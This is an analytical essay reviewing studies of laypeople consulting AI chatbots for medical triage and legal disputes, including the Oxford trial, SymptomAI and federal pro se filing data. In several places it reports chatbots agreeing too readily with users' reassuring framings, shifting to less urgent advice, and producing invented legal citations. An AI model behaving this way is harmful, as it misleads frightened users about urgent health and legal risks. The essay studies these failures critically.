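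Suppose the 55-year-old woman types that her chest has felt tight all week and asks whether it could be stress, but doesn't mention that it happens when she climbs stairs. The AI could ask when the tightness comes on, or it could reply straight away, correctly, that stress can cause a tight chest. If it lists stress, a strained muscle, heartburn and angina, the list includes the right answer, but she still has to choose it over three more comforting ones. Even if she suspects angina, she may wait until after the weekend to seek care.

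### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much accuracy is lost when laypeople consult AI about medical problems. Between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 British adults up to two of ten written scenarios each, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants imagined they were the patient, chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

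The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used an LLM: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants were counted as correct on the condition if they named at least one from that list.

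| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's replies to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, 47% of the control group named a relevant condition. Their odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the AI users, which implies that about 34% of AI users did. The control group was also more likely to name the most dangerous conditions.

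Out of every 100 cases, the models named a relevant condition in 95 when they had the whole scenario and in 69 when a participant described it, but participants gave one in their final answer in only 34. The drop between the models' replies and the participants' final answers (35 cases) was larger than the drop from having participants describe the scenario (26 cases).

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what went wrong earlier. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out facts the model needed. Seven of these participants added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but the other nine never did. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes one person who didn't mention how bad the pain was, where it was or how often it came, details that would probably have pointed to gallstones.

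The models also made mistakes. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In two other conversations, the model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the participant gave more detail.

Participants then had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.3 conditions, and 39% of these were on the list, which is hardly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. When asked for reasons, one participant said the AI had seemed pretty confident.

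AI made no clear difference to the choice of care, which matters more to a patient than naming the disease. About 43% of participants chose the right level of care, with or without AI, and all the groups tended to underestimate the urgency. The models chose correctly only 56.3% of the time when given the whole scenario, so even participants who had passed on every fact and followed the advice exactly would often have chosen the wrong level of care.

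All three models are old and far weaker than those of late 2026. The participants were also pretending to be ill, which could bias the result in either direction. Someone in real pain has more reason to read the reply carefully and can check whether it hurts to breathe in. But they may be frightened, and they don't have a doctor's written summary of their symptoms.

### When people only have to read the answer

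*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a German trial from March 2024 in which 600 people judged how urgently a patient needed care. Each person then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and judged again. The advice was based on the full case, so missing facts were not a problem.

Advice from ChatGPT did not improve people's accuracy, with 54.8% correct before they read it and 54.2% afterwards. Advice from the Ada app raised the share from 53.2% to 64.5%. Ada had been right in 19 of the 27 cases (70%) in an earlier test, so its advice closed about two-thirds of the gap between people's accuracy and its own.

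ChatGPT's advice may have been no more accurate than people's own judgement, or too vague to change their minds. Interviews with another 24 people offer some support for the second explanation, since some complained of generic replies or found the amount of information overwhelming. The result for Ada shows that laypeople can benefit from a machine's advice, so the poor choices in the Oxford trial may have had as much to do with how the models presented their answers as with the people reading them.

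### Models that ask before they answer

As of March 2025, none of the LLM studies in the review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* had let patients enter their own symptoms. Google has since run a study that did, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). It recruited American users of the Fitbit health app between June 2025 and April 2026, and 13,917 of them described real symptoms to a system running on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

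The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. One let the user lead the conversation, as an ordinary chatbot does, and the other four interviewed the user. Two of those four asked what doctors learn to ask, such as when the symptoms started, how bad they are and what makes them better or worse. The other two chose their own questions.

Researchers then compared the AI's first five suggestions with the diagnosis each participant reported getting from a health professional. The versions that interviewed the user were 28% more accurate on average than the version that let the user lead. Those that covered the standard medical questions included the reported diagnosis 77.5% of the time, and those that chose their own questions did so 72.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. If the 28% is a relative figure, the user-led version scored about 59%.

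This is strong evidence that an AI can recover facts that people leave out, because the illnesses were real and the assignment was random. SymptomAI was also more accurate than doctors who read the same conversations, although those doctors couldn't ask questions of their own. But only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and clinicians checked the AI's suggestions for 517 of them. About 40,000 people had enrolled, so most never finished a conversation and didn't get the benefit of a thorough interview.

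Breda and colleagues scored the AI's suggestions, not what people concluded from them. In the Oxford trial, participants left about half of the AI's correct suggestions out of their final answers. If better interviewing had brought a relevant condition into 95% of the Oxford conversations instead of 69%, and participants had still left out about half, about 46% would have named a relevant condition. That is roughly the same as the control group, which used search engines. Better questions alone would not have made those models more useful than the NHS website.

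Ordinary chatbots may also be asking more questions than before. OpenAI told reporters that its current ChatGPT models were roughly six times as likely as the earlier version to ask a follow-up question, according to The Star. If the earlier version rarely asked, the current models could still be asking in only a small share of conversations. The timing of the question also matters, because a patient who has read several reassuring paragraphs of advice may not get to questions at the end.

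In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the chat model OpenAI then offered to developers on four scripted cases. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In one case, the patient is vomiting and suspects food poisoning, but later turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin injection, a potentially fatal combination. None of the three models asked about long-term illnesses or medication in its first reply to this patient.

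The researchers then added a short instruction telling the models to begin with the questions most likely to change how urgent the case was. All 12 first replies then asked questions before giving any self-care advice. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medication, so the instruction didn't reliably get them to ask the right questions. The test was small, with each case run once per model and condition. Even without the instruction, all three models responded to a message about chest pain with emergency warnings and questions, which is mildly good news for the woman with tightness in her chest.

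Doctors watched AMIE interview real patients in the Boston study by Brodeur and colleagues, and they corrected or added to as many as six of the 98 conversations, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). People who use a chatbot at home don't have a doctor checking the conversation.

A Chinese trial could show whether people now make better use of what an AI tells them. Its entry in the trial register (NCT07250516), which Syfrah (2025) reproduces, describes 48 written cases. Participants first guessed the diagnosis and the urgency without help, then used either DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again. The researchers also gave the cases to 33 doctors and to four models working alone. The trial finished in July 2025 with 6,360 participants, according to AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large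 Language Model Collaboration in China*. No results seem to have appeared by December 2026.

The researchers planned to exclude anyone who finished in less than six minutes with DeepSeek or less than three with a search engine. The higher cutoff for DeepSeek may simply reflect that using a chatbot takes longer, but it could also leave that group with more careful people and make the AI look better than it is.

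People probably lose fewer correct answers now than they did in 2024, because models' knowledge has improved and so have the questions some models generate. But no published trial seems to have measured the decisions users make after consulting a leading 2026 model.

### Leading questions and agreeable answers

Several people in the Oxford trial mostly asked closed questions, such as whether their symptoms could be related to stress. Such questions can lead to a bad result even when the model answers correctly. Stress can cause headaches, chest pain and stomach trouble, so "yes, it could" is usually true, but it doesn't tell people what is wrong, which is what they wanted to know.

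A model can also give too much weight to the user's own view of the problem. According to Hua and colleagues, reassurance from a friend or relative multiplied the odds of a changed recommendation by 11.7 in borderline cases in the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health. The changes were usually towards less urgent care. For example, reassurance would raise a 10% chance of a change to about 57%, though the true figure could be from 29% to 80%.

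People with legal problems look for agreement too. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, by the law reform charity JUSTICE, examines real conversations that people in the UK had with chatbots about their disputes. In one, a person described a possible medical negligence claim and asked whether the chatbot agreed with their assessment. JUSTICE cites evidence that training chatbots to be friendly and validating makes them more likely to make mistakes and reinforce false beliefs. Frightened people who want comfort may therefore get worse advice, though JUSTICE did not assess whether the replies in the conversations it examined were correct.

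When Hua and colleagues' scripted patients announced a dangerous plan, such as drinking alcohol and going to sleep with severe stomach pain, the models objected in eight of nine conversations, even without special instructions. They seem better at rejecting a plainly unsafe plan than at questioning a harmless-sounding explanation. The woman would probably learn more by asking what could cause tightness on the stairs, and which causes are urgent, than by asking whether it is stress.

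### Using AI alongside a doctor

A single conversation about an invented illness also leaves out what happens afterward. In *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), 25 patients in China kept diaries for four weeks about using LLMs while getting medical care, and then gave interviews. The patients used LLMs before and after appointments to understand medical terms, communicate with their doctors and question treatment decisions. They also used them for company and emotional support.

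Using AI in this way gives people more chances to catch a mistake. If a patient wrongly concludes that she has heartburn, her doctor may correct her, and if she doesn't understand the doctor, she can ask an LLM to explain. It could also make a mistake harder to correct, if the patient arrives convinced and argues with a doctor who is right. The diaries can't show which happens more often, because the study recorded patients' experiences and not whether the advice was correct. The researchers had also told participants at the start that LLMs were no replacement for professional care, which may have made them more cautious than most users.

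Many people don't act on the advice AI gives them. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used a chatbot for health information. About 48% of these users had followed its advice, and 19% had checked it against another source. Both figures were lower than for search engines and health websites. Ignoring a chatbot's advice is sensible when the advice is wrong, but people who rarely check it have little way of knowing whether it is.

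Researchers know less about what laypeople get from consulting AI than one might think from the numbers. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that experiments on whether people follow a chatbot's medical advice had mostly measured their stated intentions rather than their actions.

### Asking about a legal problem

Of the 1,428 people in JUSTICE's survey (December 2025 to January 2026) who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 16.3% had used a chatbot for help with it. Only 6% of these chatbot users had relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users used 3.7 sources of help on average, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. Some asked the chatbot about their rights or asked it to draft a letter, and others used it to check their solicitor's work.

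Many people tell a chatbot very little about their situation. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) analysed 3,847 legal questions that 1,252 people put to GPT-4, and about 70% contained no facts about the person's case. This is often harmless, because 65% of all the questions asked for general information, such as how a procedure works. But 35% asked for advice and only 30% included any facts, so at least 5% must have asked for advice on a case without describing it.

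People who do describe their case may not know which facts matter. In a small experiment in *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), eight law students and eight other undergraduates read about real Chinese lawsuits for two minutes each, then described each case from memory as if they were the person suing. The two groups' descriptions were similar in length, but the law students included 86.6% of the key facts and the others 68.1%. The gap may be smaller in real life, because people remember their own disputes far better than a page they have just read. But they would still leave out important facts that they think are irrelevant. The tenant might write at length about his landlord's rudeness and never mention that the heating had been broken all winter, which in some places could be a defence.

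A lawyer would ask about the condition of the flat. When Zhang and colleagues gave three advanced models descriptions that lacked essential facts, the models told the user that something was missing in only 4% to 7% of cases, and in 34% to 41% they predicted the court's ruling anyway.

The researchers then instructed ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to ask for missing facts before making a prediction. This generally helped, but the models' predictions were still 24% worse on average than when they had all the facts from the start. When the models were required to ask a question, Claude Opus 5 did best, asking a useful one in 74% of cases. These cases were harder than most because the researchers had removed decisive facts.

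However, an LLM played the client, and LLMs are better clients than people. When Bean and colleagues reran the Oxford trial with an LLM in place of each participant, the LLMs named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with about 34% for real people. A model that gets the facts from a simulated tenant may do worse with a real one.

Law has no equivalent of the Oxford trial, as no finished trial seems to have tested whether people without a lawyer do better when they use AI. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that results for self-represented people have hardly changed since AI became widely available, but court statistics can't replace a trial. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) describes planned tests of two tools with the Los Angeles Superior Court. One will help court staff find legal errors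 before the court rules against a tenant who hasn't responded, and the other will collect facts from people and direct them to legal help. These trials should produce much better evidence about AI in eviction cases, but neither tool is a chatbot that tenants consult on their own.

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, warns that AI can omit key steps and that people representing themselves may lack the experience to notice. Yet some of the most important steps are simple, such as filing an answer to an eviction case. More than half of tenants in Los Angeles eviction cases in 2023 never filed one, and about a third of cases ended in a default judgment. A chatbot that got the tenant to file his answer within three weeks could help him a lot, even if it never asked about the heating.

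## What changes when AI is the fallback

A chatbot that can help the tenant answer his landlord's lawsuit can also help other people start lawsuits. Someone with a grievance used to have to pay a lawyer, struggle through the paperwork alone or let the matter go. AI makes it much easier to handle the paperwork without a lawyer. Whether people end up better off depends largely on what they would have done otherwise.

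### Hire a lawyer, go it alone or drop the claim

Zhang and colleagues set out this choice as a simple model in their November 2026 paper on AI and legal services. All three researchers work for micro1, a company that publishes legal AI benchmarks, although their court figures come from public records. In the model, a person has a claim worth v if it succeeds, and picks the option with the highest expected value:

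Hire a lawyer: πL × v − fee

Self-represent: πS × v − drafting cost

Drop the claim: 0

πL is the chance of winning with a lawyer and πS the chance of winning alone. The drafting cost includes the value of the person's own time. AI lowers this cost, and the model assumes that it doesn't change either chance of winning.

Suppose people win 60% of their cases with a lawyer, who charges $6,000, and 30% on their own, and that AI cuts the cost of drafting from $2,000 to $500. These numbers are invented.

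| Best option | Value of the claim before AI | Value of the claim with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it | Under $6,667 | Under $1,667 |
| Self-represent | $6,667 to $13,333 | $1,667 to $18,333 |
| Hire a lawyer | Over $13,333 | Over $18,333 |

Filing alone is worthwhile when 30% of the claim exceeds the drafting cost. Drafting with AI costs $500, so the claim must exceed $1,667 ($500 / 0.3). A lawyer adds 30 percentage points to the chance of winning but costs $5,500 more than drafting with AI, so hiring one is worthwhile only for claims above $18,333 ($5,500 / 0.3).

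Before AI, someone with a $4,000 claim would have dropped it. Now they can file alone and gain $700 on average. Someone with a $10,000 claim would have gone to court alone anyway, and now saves $1,500. Someone with a $16,000 claim would have hired a lawyer, and now files alone. Their chance of winning falls from 60% to 30%, but their average gain rises from $3,600 to $4,300 because they don't pay a lawyer's fee. People can lose more often and still be better off on average, as long as they judge their chances correctly.

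Now suppose that people who use AI believe they would win 45% of the time alone, when the true figure is still 30%. They would represent themselves in claims worth anywhere from $1,111 to $36,667. Those who file small claims that aren't worth pursuing would lose at most $167 on average. But someone with a $30,000 claim who goes without a lawyer would expect to get $8,500 instead of $12,000, a loss of $3,500. Overconfidence therefore does most of its financial harm to people who could have had a lawyer, and much less to those who would otherwise have had no help.

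Many American lawyers who represent injured people take a share of the winnings instead of a fixed fee, and turn down cases that look weak or small. A person with a $30,000 claim that no lawyer will take can either drop it or pursue it without a lawyer. AI makes the second option better by making legal documents cheaper to draft.

The zero in the model is also wrong for anyone who is being sued. If the tenant does nothing, he will probably lose by default and owe the eight months' rent, and he can't count on the court to spot a flaw in the landlord's papers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. In 4% of them, major defects should have prevented the judgment, and in 10%, inconsistencies should have reduced the amount. These cases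 weren't evictions, but they show that a defendant who stays silent can receive a judgment the court should have refused or reduced.

### More people in federal court without a lawyer

American federal courts are the best place to test the model because they record whether each side has a lawyer. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) analysed about 2.8 million civil cases filed between fiscal years 2008 and 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the plaintiff (the person suing) had no lawyer in 11.33% of cases. The average since then is 16.94%, and the share had reached 22.30% by the last quarter of fiscal 2025.

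The share rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before ChatGPT's release and by about three points a year afterwards. That looks more like the spread of a new technology than the effect of a single new court rule.

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found the same break in similar records and showed that it came almost entirely from plaintiffs. An average of 19,705 people a year sued without a lawyer from 2015 to 2022, and 39,167 did in 2025. Over the same period, the number of people defending themselves without a lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Defendants don't choose to go to court, so easier drafting has less effect on how many of them appear. The federal figures are therefore weak evidence about people in the tenant's position, whose cases are usually in state courts.

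The model predicts that some people who would have dropped their claims and some who would have hired a lawyer will represent themselves instead. If most of the new self-represented litigants would have hired a lawyer, the number of cases with lawyers should have fallen. Cohen-Sasson's quarterly average fell by only 3.2%, and part of that decline began before ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues find that cases in which everyone had a lawyer rose by 21% between 2022 and 2025, though they were still 3% below their 2019 level. Whether the number rose or fell depends on the starting year, but no starting year shows a large shift away from lawyers.

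These totals can't rule out some switching. If 5,000 people gave up their lawyers in a year and 5,000 others hired one, the number of represented cases would stay the same. Household spending on legal services doesn't settle the question either. Adjusted for prices, it was 12.1% above its earlier trend in 2025, but it was already 8.7% above that trend in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

Some direct evidence suggests that people new to litigation are using AI to sue. Cohen-Sasson looked for complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit) whose style suggested AI drafting. In 79.4% of these, the plaintiff's name had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70.2% of other complaints. A few habitual litigants filing more and more lawsuits would have produced the opposite pattern. But a first appearance in the sample doesn't show that the person had never sued before, or that they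 couldn't have hired a lawyer.

The newcomers don't seem to be mainly the poorest people. Courts let plaintiffs who can't afford the filing fee start a case without paying it in advance, and the share of self-represented plaintiffs with such a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. The number with a waiver must still have grown by about 30%, because the total number of self-represented plaintiffs rose so much. Many of the newcomers without a waiver may earn too much to qualify for legal aid but not enough to afford a lawyer.

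### How much of the rise comes from AI

A before-and-after comparison can't separate AI from anything else that changed after 2022. Zhang and colleagues tried to do so by comparing ordinary civil cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 federal districts:

Estimated effect = change in self-representation outside prison − change among prisoners

A higher filing fee or a backlog at one courthouse should affect both prisoners and other litigants. Prisoners presumably have much less access to chatbots, so a rise in self-representation that appears only outside prison is more likely to come from AI. By fiscal 2025, self-representation outside prison had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions. This relative rise had begun before ChatGPT, and adjusting for the earlier trend reduces the estimate to 5.7 points.

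Outside prison, the share of cases with a self-represented party rose by 5.2 points, from 11.6% to 16.8%. The estimate is larger than that partly because self-representation among prisoners, the comparison group, fell to 89.5%, below its usual range of 91% to 94%. Chatbots are unlikely to have caused that fall. It also limits the comparison that about nine in ten prisoners already represented themselves, so their share had little room to rise even if something in the courts was pushing it up.

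Still, the size of the change is unusual. When the researchers pretended that AI had arrived in earlier years, the largest three-year rise was 2.4 points, compared with 4.6 for the real date. Most of the increase came in fiscal 2025, when ChatGPT had more than three times as many weekly users as the year before. But anything else that affected people outside prison in 2025 would show up in the same figures. Stricter immigration enforcement, for example, brought a wave of petitions from detained immigrants. In the case-level records, immigration cases account for roughly an eighth of the extra self-represented plaintiffs.

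Zhang and colleagues argue that the pattern across types of case suggests AI contributed to the rise in self-representation, as do Shah and Levy, because the rise was largest where writing the complaint is a large part of the work. The last column of the table is calculated from Zhang and colleagues' figures.

| Type of case | Self-represented plaintiffs, 2010–22 | 2025 | Rise in points | Relative rise |
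|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 26.1% | 38.5% | 12.4 | 48% |
| Other federal statutes | 11.2% | 21.5% | 10.3 | 92% |
| Contract | 4.2% | 6.7% | 2.5 | 60% |
| Injury and other torts | 7.9% | 10.3% | 2.4 | 30% |
| Labour | 2.9% | 4.4% | 1.5 | 52% |
| Intellectual property | 2.9% | 3.4% | 0.5 | 17% |
| Social security | 6.4% | 4.0% | −2.4 | −38% |

Self-representation rose markedly in civil rights cases and hardly at all in contract and labour cases when measured in percentage points, but in relative terms it rose slightly more in contract and labour cases. If AI had increased self-representation by half in every type of case, the types that already had many self-represented plaintiffs would show the largest rise in points. The differences between case types are therefore weaker evidence for the effect of easier drafting than they first appear. The small change in intellectual property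 cases does fit that explanation, since a patent case takes far more than a well-written complaint.

Small claims in California offer a better check, because AI saves little drafting there. The plaintiff fills in a one-page form, and lawyers can't appear at the hearing. Filings there have not risen. The rise in federal court is also too widespread for a local rule or one busy courthouse to explain. In all but six states, more people represented themselves in federal court in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

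Even so, Shah and Levy call their study descriptive and don't claim to have measured a causal effect. Everyone gained access to the same chatbots at about the same time, so there was no comparison group of ordinary Americans without access.

### Signs of AI in the documents

Researchers can also look for AI in the complaints themselves. Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs on three features common in AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots use often, and a varied vocabulary. Some people write like that without help, so Cohen-Sasson counted only the increase over complaints from before ChatGPT. The increase was 13.9 percentage points among complaints written freely instead of on a court's standard form, and 9.8 points for both kinds together.

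Those figures are too low for visible AI drafting to explain the whole rise in self-representation. Self-represented filings rose from an average of 4,152 per quarter to 6,423, so about 35% of recent filings are above the earlier average. Even if AI use produced the AI-like text in 9.8% of recent complaints, and none of those complaints would have been filed without it, they would account for only a little over a quarter of the increase. This estimate is rough because the complaints come from only two types of case. The rest of the increase must come from other causes or from AI help that leaves no trace in the complaint, such as a chatbot telling someone that they have a claim or writing a draft that they then rewrite.

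Shah and Levy ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year, including those by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The share flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark behind Pangram's reputation for accuracy contained no legal text, and that AI detectors have a record of wrongly flagging non-native English speakers. The single false alarm among 800 older complaints largely answers the first objection, because those were real legal documents. It is less reassuring about non-native speakers, because the archive contains relatively few complaints by self-represented people and the detector had little chance to misjudge their English.

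Such estimates can change greatly with the method used. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, a November 2026 summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a study of state courts in which one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara County complaints, depending on its settings. To get documents they knew were written with AI, the researchers drew on filings in which judges had caught invented citations. They then estimated how many new complaints looked more like those filings than like complaints from before ChatGPT.

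By this measure, AI-assisted complaints in Santa Clara rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar share for San Francisco and notes that both figures exclude debt collection. The method probably misses careful users, since its examples of AI writing come from people who didn't check their citations. The figures are still the best evidence so far that AI has reached the state courts, which handle over 90% of American civil cases, but they don't show how many of these lawsuits would have been filed without AI.

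### Why more dismissals need not mean more harm

Complaints flagged for AI use did worse in court than others. Among finished cases with freely written complaints, Cohen-Sasson found that judges had dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the rest. The flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant answered. Among cases that ended in a clear judgment for one side, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged ones and 8.4% of the rest. But only 47 flagged cases ended that way, with about three wins, which is far too few to tell whether AI helped or hurt.

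Timing could partly explain the gap in dismissals. Flagged complaints became more common every year, so they are newer on average. A new case that has already finished must have finished quickly, and judges often end cases quickly by dismissing them. Strong cases from the same months may still be open.

Shah and Levy reduced this problem by studying only cases filed at least 180 days before their data ended, and counting only what happened within 180 days of filing. They included all self-represented cases, whether or not the complaint showed signs of AI use.

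| Outcome within 180 days | Before AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by a judge | about 60% | 63% |
| Settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

By this measure, the mix of outcomes hardly changed while the number of cases roughly doubled. Settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Cohen-Sasson's win rate ignores settlements, although plaintiffs usually get something from them. But the 180-day limit leaves out slower cases, which may include many of the strongest.

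If flagged complaints do fail more often, the reason may be that cheaper drafting brings in weaker claims, even when every plaintiff judges the odds perfectly. In the model, when drafting costs $2,000, a $10,000 claim is worth filing alone only if the chance of winning is at least 20%. When drafting costs $500, a 5% chance is enough.

Imagine that 100 people sue without AI and judges dismiss 54 of the cases. Another 50 people then sue because of advice from AI, and judges dismiss 37 of their cases. The dismissal rate rises from 54% to 61%, although nobody in the original group did any worse. Thirteen of the newcomers got past dismissal, and 37 spent time and money on a case that failed. Whether the newcomers gained overall depends on how much the 13 recovered and how much the 37 lost.

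Other explanations are less innocent. Flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others, but a federal judge deciding whether to dismiss a case mainly considers whether the facts in the complaint support a plausible claim. LLMs are good at producing legal-sounding text, but they often don't prompt users for facts they have left out. Cohen-Sasson also suggests that chatbots may agree too readily with a user who feels wronged, which would create the kind of overconfidence that does the most harm when people could have hired a lawyer.

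Court records aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, because they include only people who filed. A convincing study would randomly offer AI help to some people with a legal problem and follow everyone, including those who settled by letter, hired a lawyer or gave up. It would also need to track how much each person spent and recovered, since a plaintiff who wins can still spend more on the case than they recover.

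### Costs to courts and opponents

The model includes only what the plaintiff gains and spends. Courts have to read whatever arrives, and they can't hire more judges when filings rise, because Congress sets the number of federal judgeships. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* describes a plaintiff who used ChatGPT and Claude to refile a failed lawsuit, with 50 additional filings. Court staff had to read and catalogue each one before the judge, Patrick Schiltz, dismissed the case again in a 14-page ruling. Schiltz told the New York Times he considers the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts."

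One plaintiff with 50 filings isn't typical, but the averages have risen too. Shah and Levy counted entries in court dockets, which list every motion, response, order and hearing. By the second quarter of 2025, a self-represented case generated 23.3 entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. The total from self-represented people rose by 158% in the average court, more because the number of cases rose (by about 87%) than because each case had more entries (38%).

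Docket entries per case also rose when both sides had a lawyer, from 18.2 to 22.5, perhaps because lawyers use AI too. So far the extra paperwork hasn't made cases take longer, with or without lawyers. Judges may be working harder or spending less time on each document, but docket records can't show which.

Courts could use AI to cope. In Worledge and colleagues' experiment, an AI assistant that cited its sources reduced reviewers' errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34% when they had to search long files. The gains were smaller for other parts of the work. Current guidance doesn't allow federal judges to draft opinions with AI, so they can't yet use it to write faster the way litigants do.

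Lawsuits drafted with AI also cost the opposing side money, because in the United States each side normally pays for its own lawyer, even when it wins. Lee (2026) reports in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* that lawyers for mortgage companies are seeing many AI-drafted suits full of invented citations and arguments that courts have already rejected. In Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, defence lawyers advise assessing such claims early to control the cost. These lawyers are paid by the companies being sued, so their accounts are better evidence that the problem exists than of its size.

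The person whose $4,000 claim became worth filing expects to gain $700. The company being sued would pay $1,200 on average (30% of $4,000), plus its lawyer's fee, say $3,000. It would therefore save money by settling for anything below $4,200, which is more than the whole claim is worth. That pressure can help people with good claims get what they are owed, but it can also win settlements for people with bad ones. The rise in settlements is good news only to the extent that the claims behind them were sound, and nobody has measured that.

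If the claim is sound, the company owed the money, so its payment isn't a loss to society. The loss is the time that the court and everyone involved spend on the case. That time may still be well spent if companies behave better once customers with small claims can afford to sue.

### When AI is the fallback for a doctor

Someone with a new symptom can similarly see a doctor, rely on what they can find out themselves, or wait. OpenAI counts 40 million daily users, and 21% of people in Yun and Bickmore's small survey had used a chatbot for health information. Both figures suggest that asking AI about health has become ordinary.

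More than a third of American adults in the KFF poll had skipped or postponed some care because of the cost. That doesn't mean a third of the people asking chatbots have no doctor, since people with good doctors ask too.

AI advice can replace a visit to a doctor or prompt one. People who file a court case alone have usually decided against a lawyer, at least for now, but someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom may still see a doctor. For a woman with tightness in her chest, the most useful thing a chatbot can do is tell her to go to a clinic today. The chatbot's effect depends on when, or whether, she would otherwise have gone.

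For that reason, the number of visits to doctors would be as ambiguous as the number of lawsuits. Suppose that 1,000 people have a new symptom, and that without AI 700 would see a doctor and 300 wouldn't. AI persuades 60 of the 300 to go and reassures 70 of the 700 into staying at home. Visits fall by ten whether AI has done a great deal of good, because the 60 were seriously ill and the 70 had colds, or a great deal of harm, because it was the other way round.

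Evidence on whether people see doctors more, less or later after asking AI is much more limited than the evidence on lawsuits. Experiments on chatbots' medical advice have mostly recorded what people said they would do. The Oxford trial found no evidence that 2024 models helped people choose the right level of care, but it can't show what happens when someone is really ill, can't afford an appointment and has a newer model to ask.

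About half of the chatbot users in Yun and Bickmore's survey had followed the advice they received, so the advice probably changes what some people do. Researchers could test this by giving a random group of people access to a good health chatbot and comparing their medical records with those of people outside the group a year later. The useful measures would be how long people with serious illnesses took to reach a doctor and how many people with minor ones made an unnecessary trip.

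## Whether giving AI to professionals narrows the differences between them

AI can also affect the advice that patients and clients get from their own doctor or lawyer. The woman with tightness in her chest may never open a chatbot, but her family doctor might use one. If AI helps weak professionals most, she gets better advice without having to know whether her doctor is good, which patients can rarely find out. She still has to find a good doctor if AI helps strong professionals just as much.

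### What would show a narrowing

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weaker doctor gets 60% of diagnoses right and a stronger one 80%, and that each adopts an AI's answer in a randomly chosen share of cases.

| | Weaker doctor | Stronger doctor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| AI is right 85% of the time, both adopt half its answers | 72.5% | 82.5% | 10 points |
| AI is right 70% of the time, both adopt half its answers | 65% | 75% | 10 points |
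| AI is right 85% of the time, weaker doctor adopts 20% and stronger 80% | 65% | 84% | 19 points |

The gap halves in the second and third rows, but in the third the stronger doctor's patients are worse off than before. In the last row the gap hardly changes, because the doctor who most needs the AI mostly ignores it. Whether the gap narrows therefore depends on who follows the advice as well as how good the advice is.

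A trial can look for narrowing by comparing how much weak and strong professionals gain. But a low score, like a lawyer's unusually good record, is partly luck. People who score badly therefore tend to score closer to the average next time even if nothing has helped them, which is called regression to the mean. If the AI does nothing at all:

Apparent gain = (1 − reliability) × shortfall on the first test

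If the test's reliability is 0.5, a doctor who scored ten points below average without AI would seem to gain five points from a useless AI, and a doctor who scored ten points above average would seem to lose five. Researchers can avoid this error by ranking people on one set of cases and measuring their gains on another, or by giving a comparison group a second test without AI.

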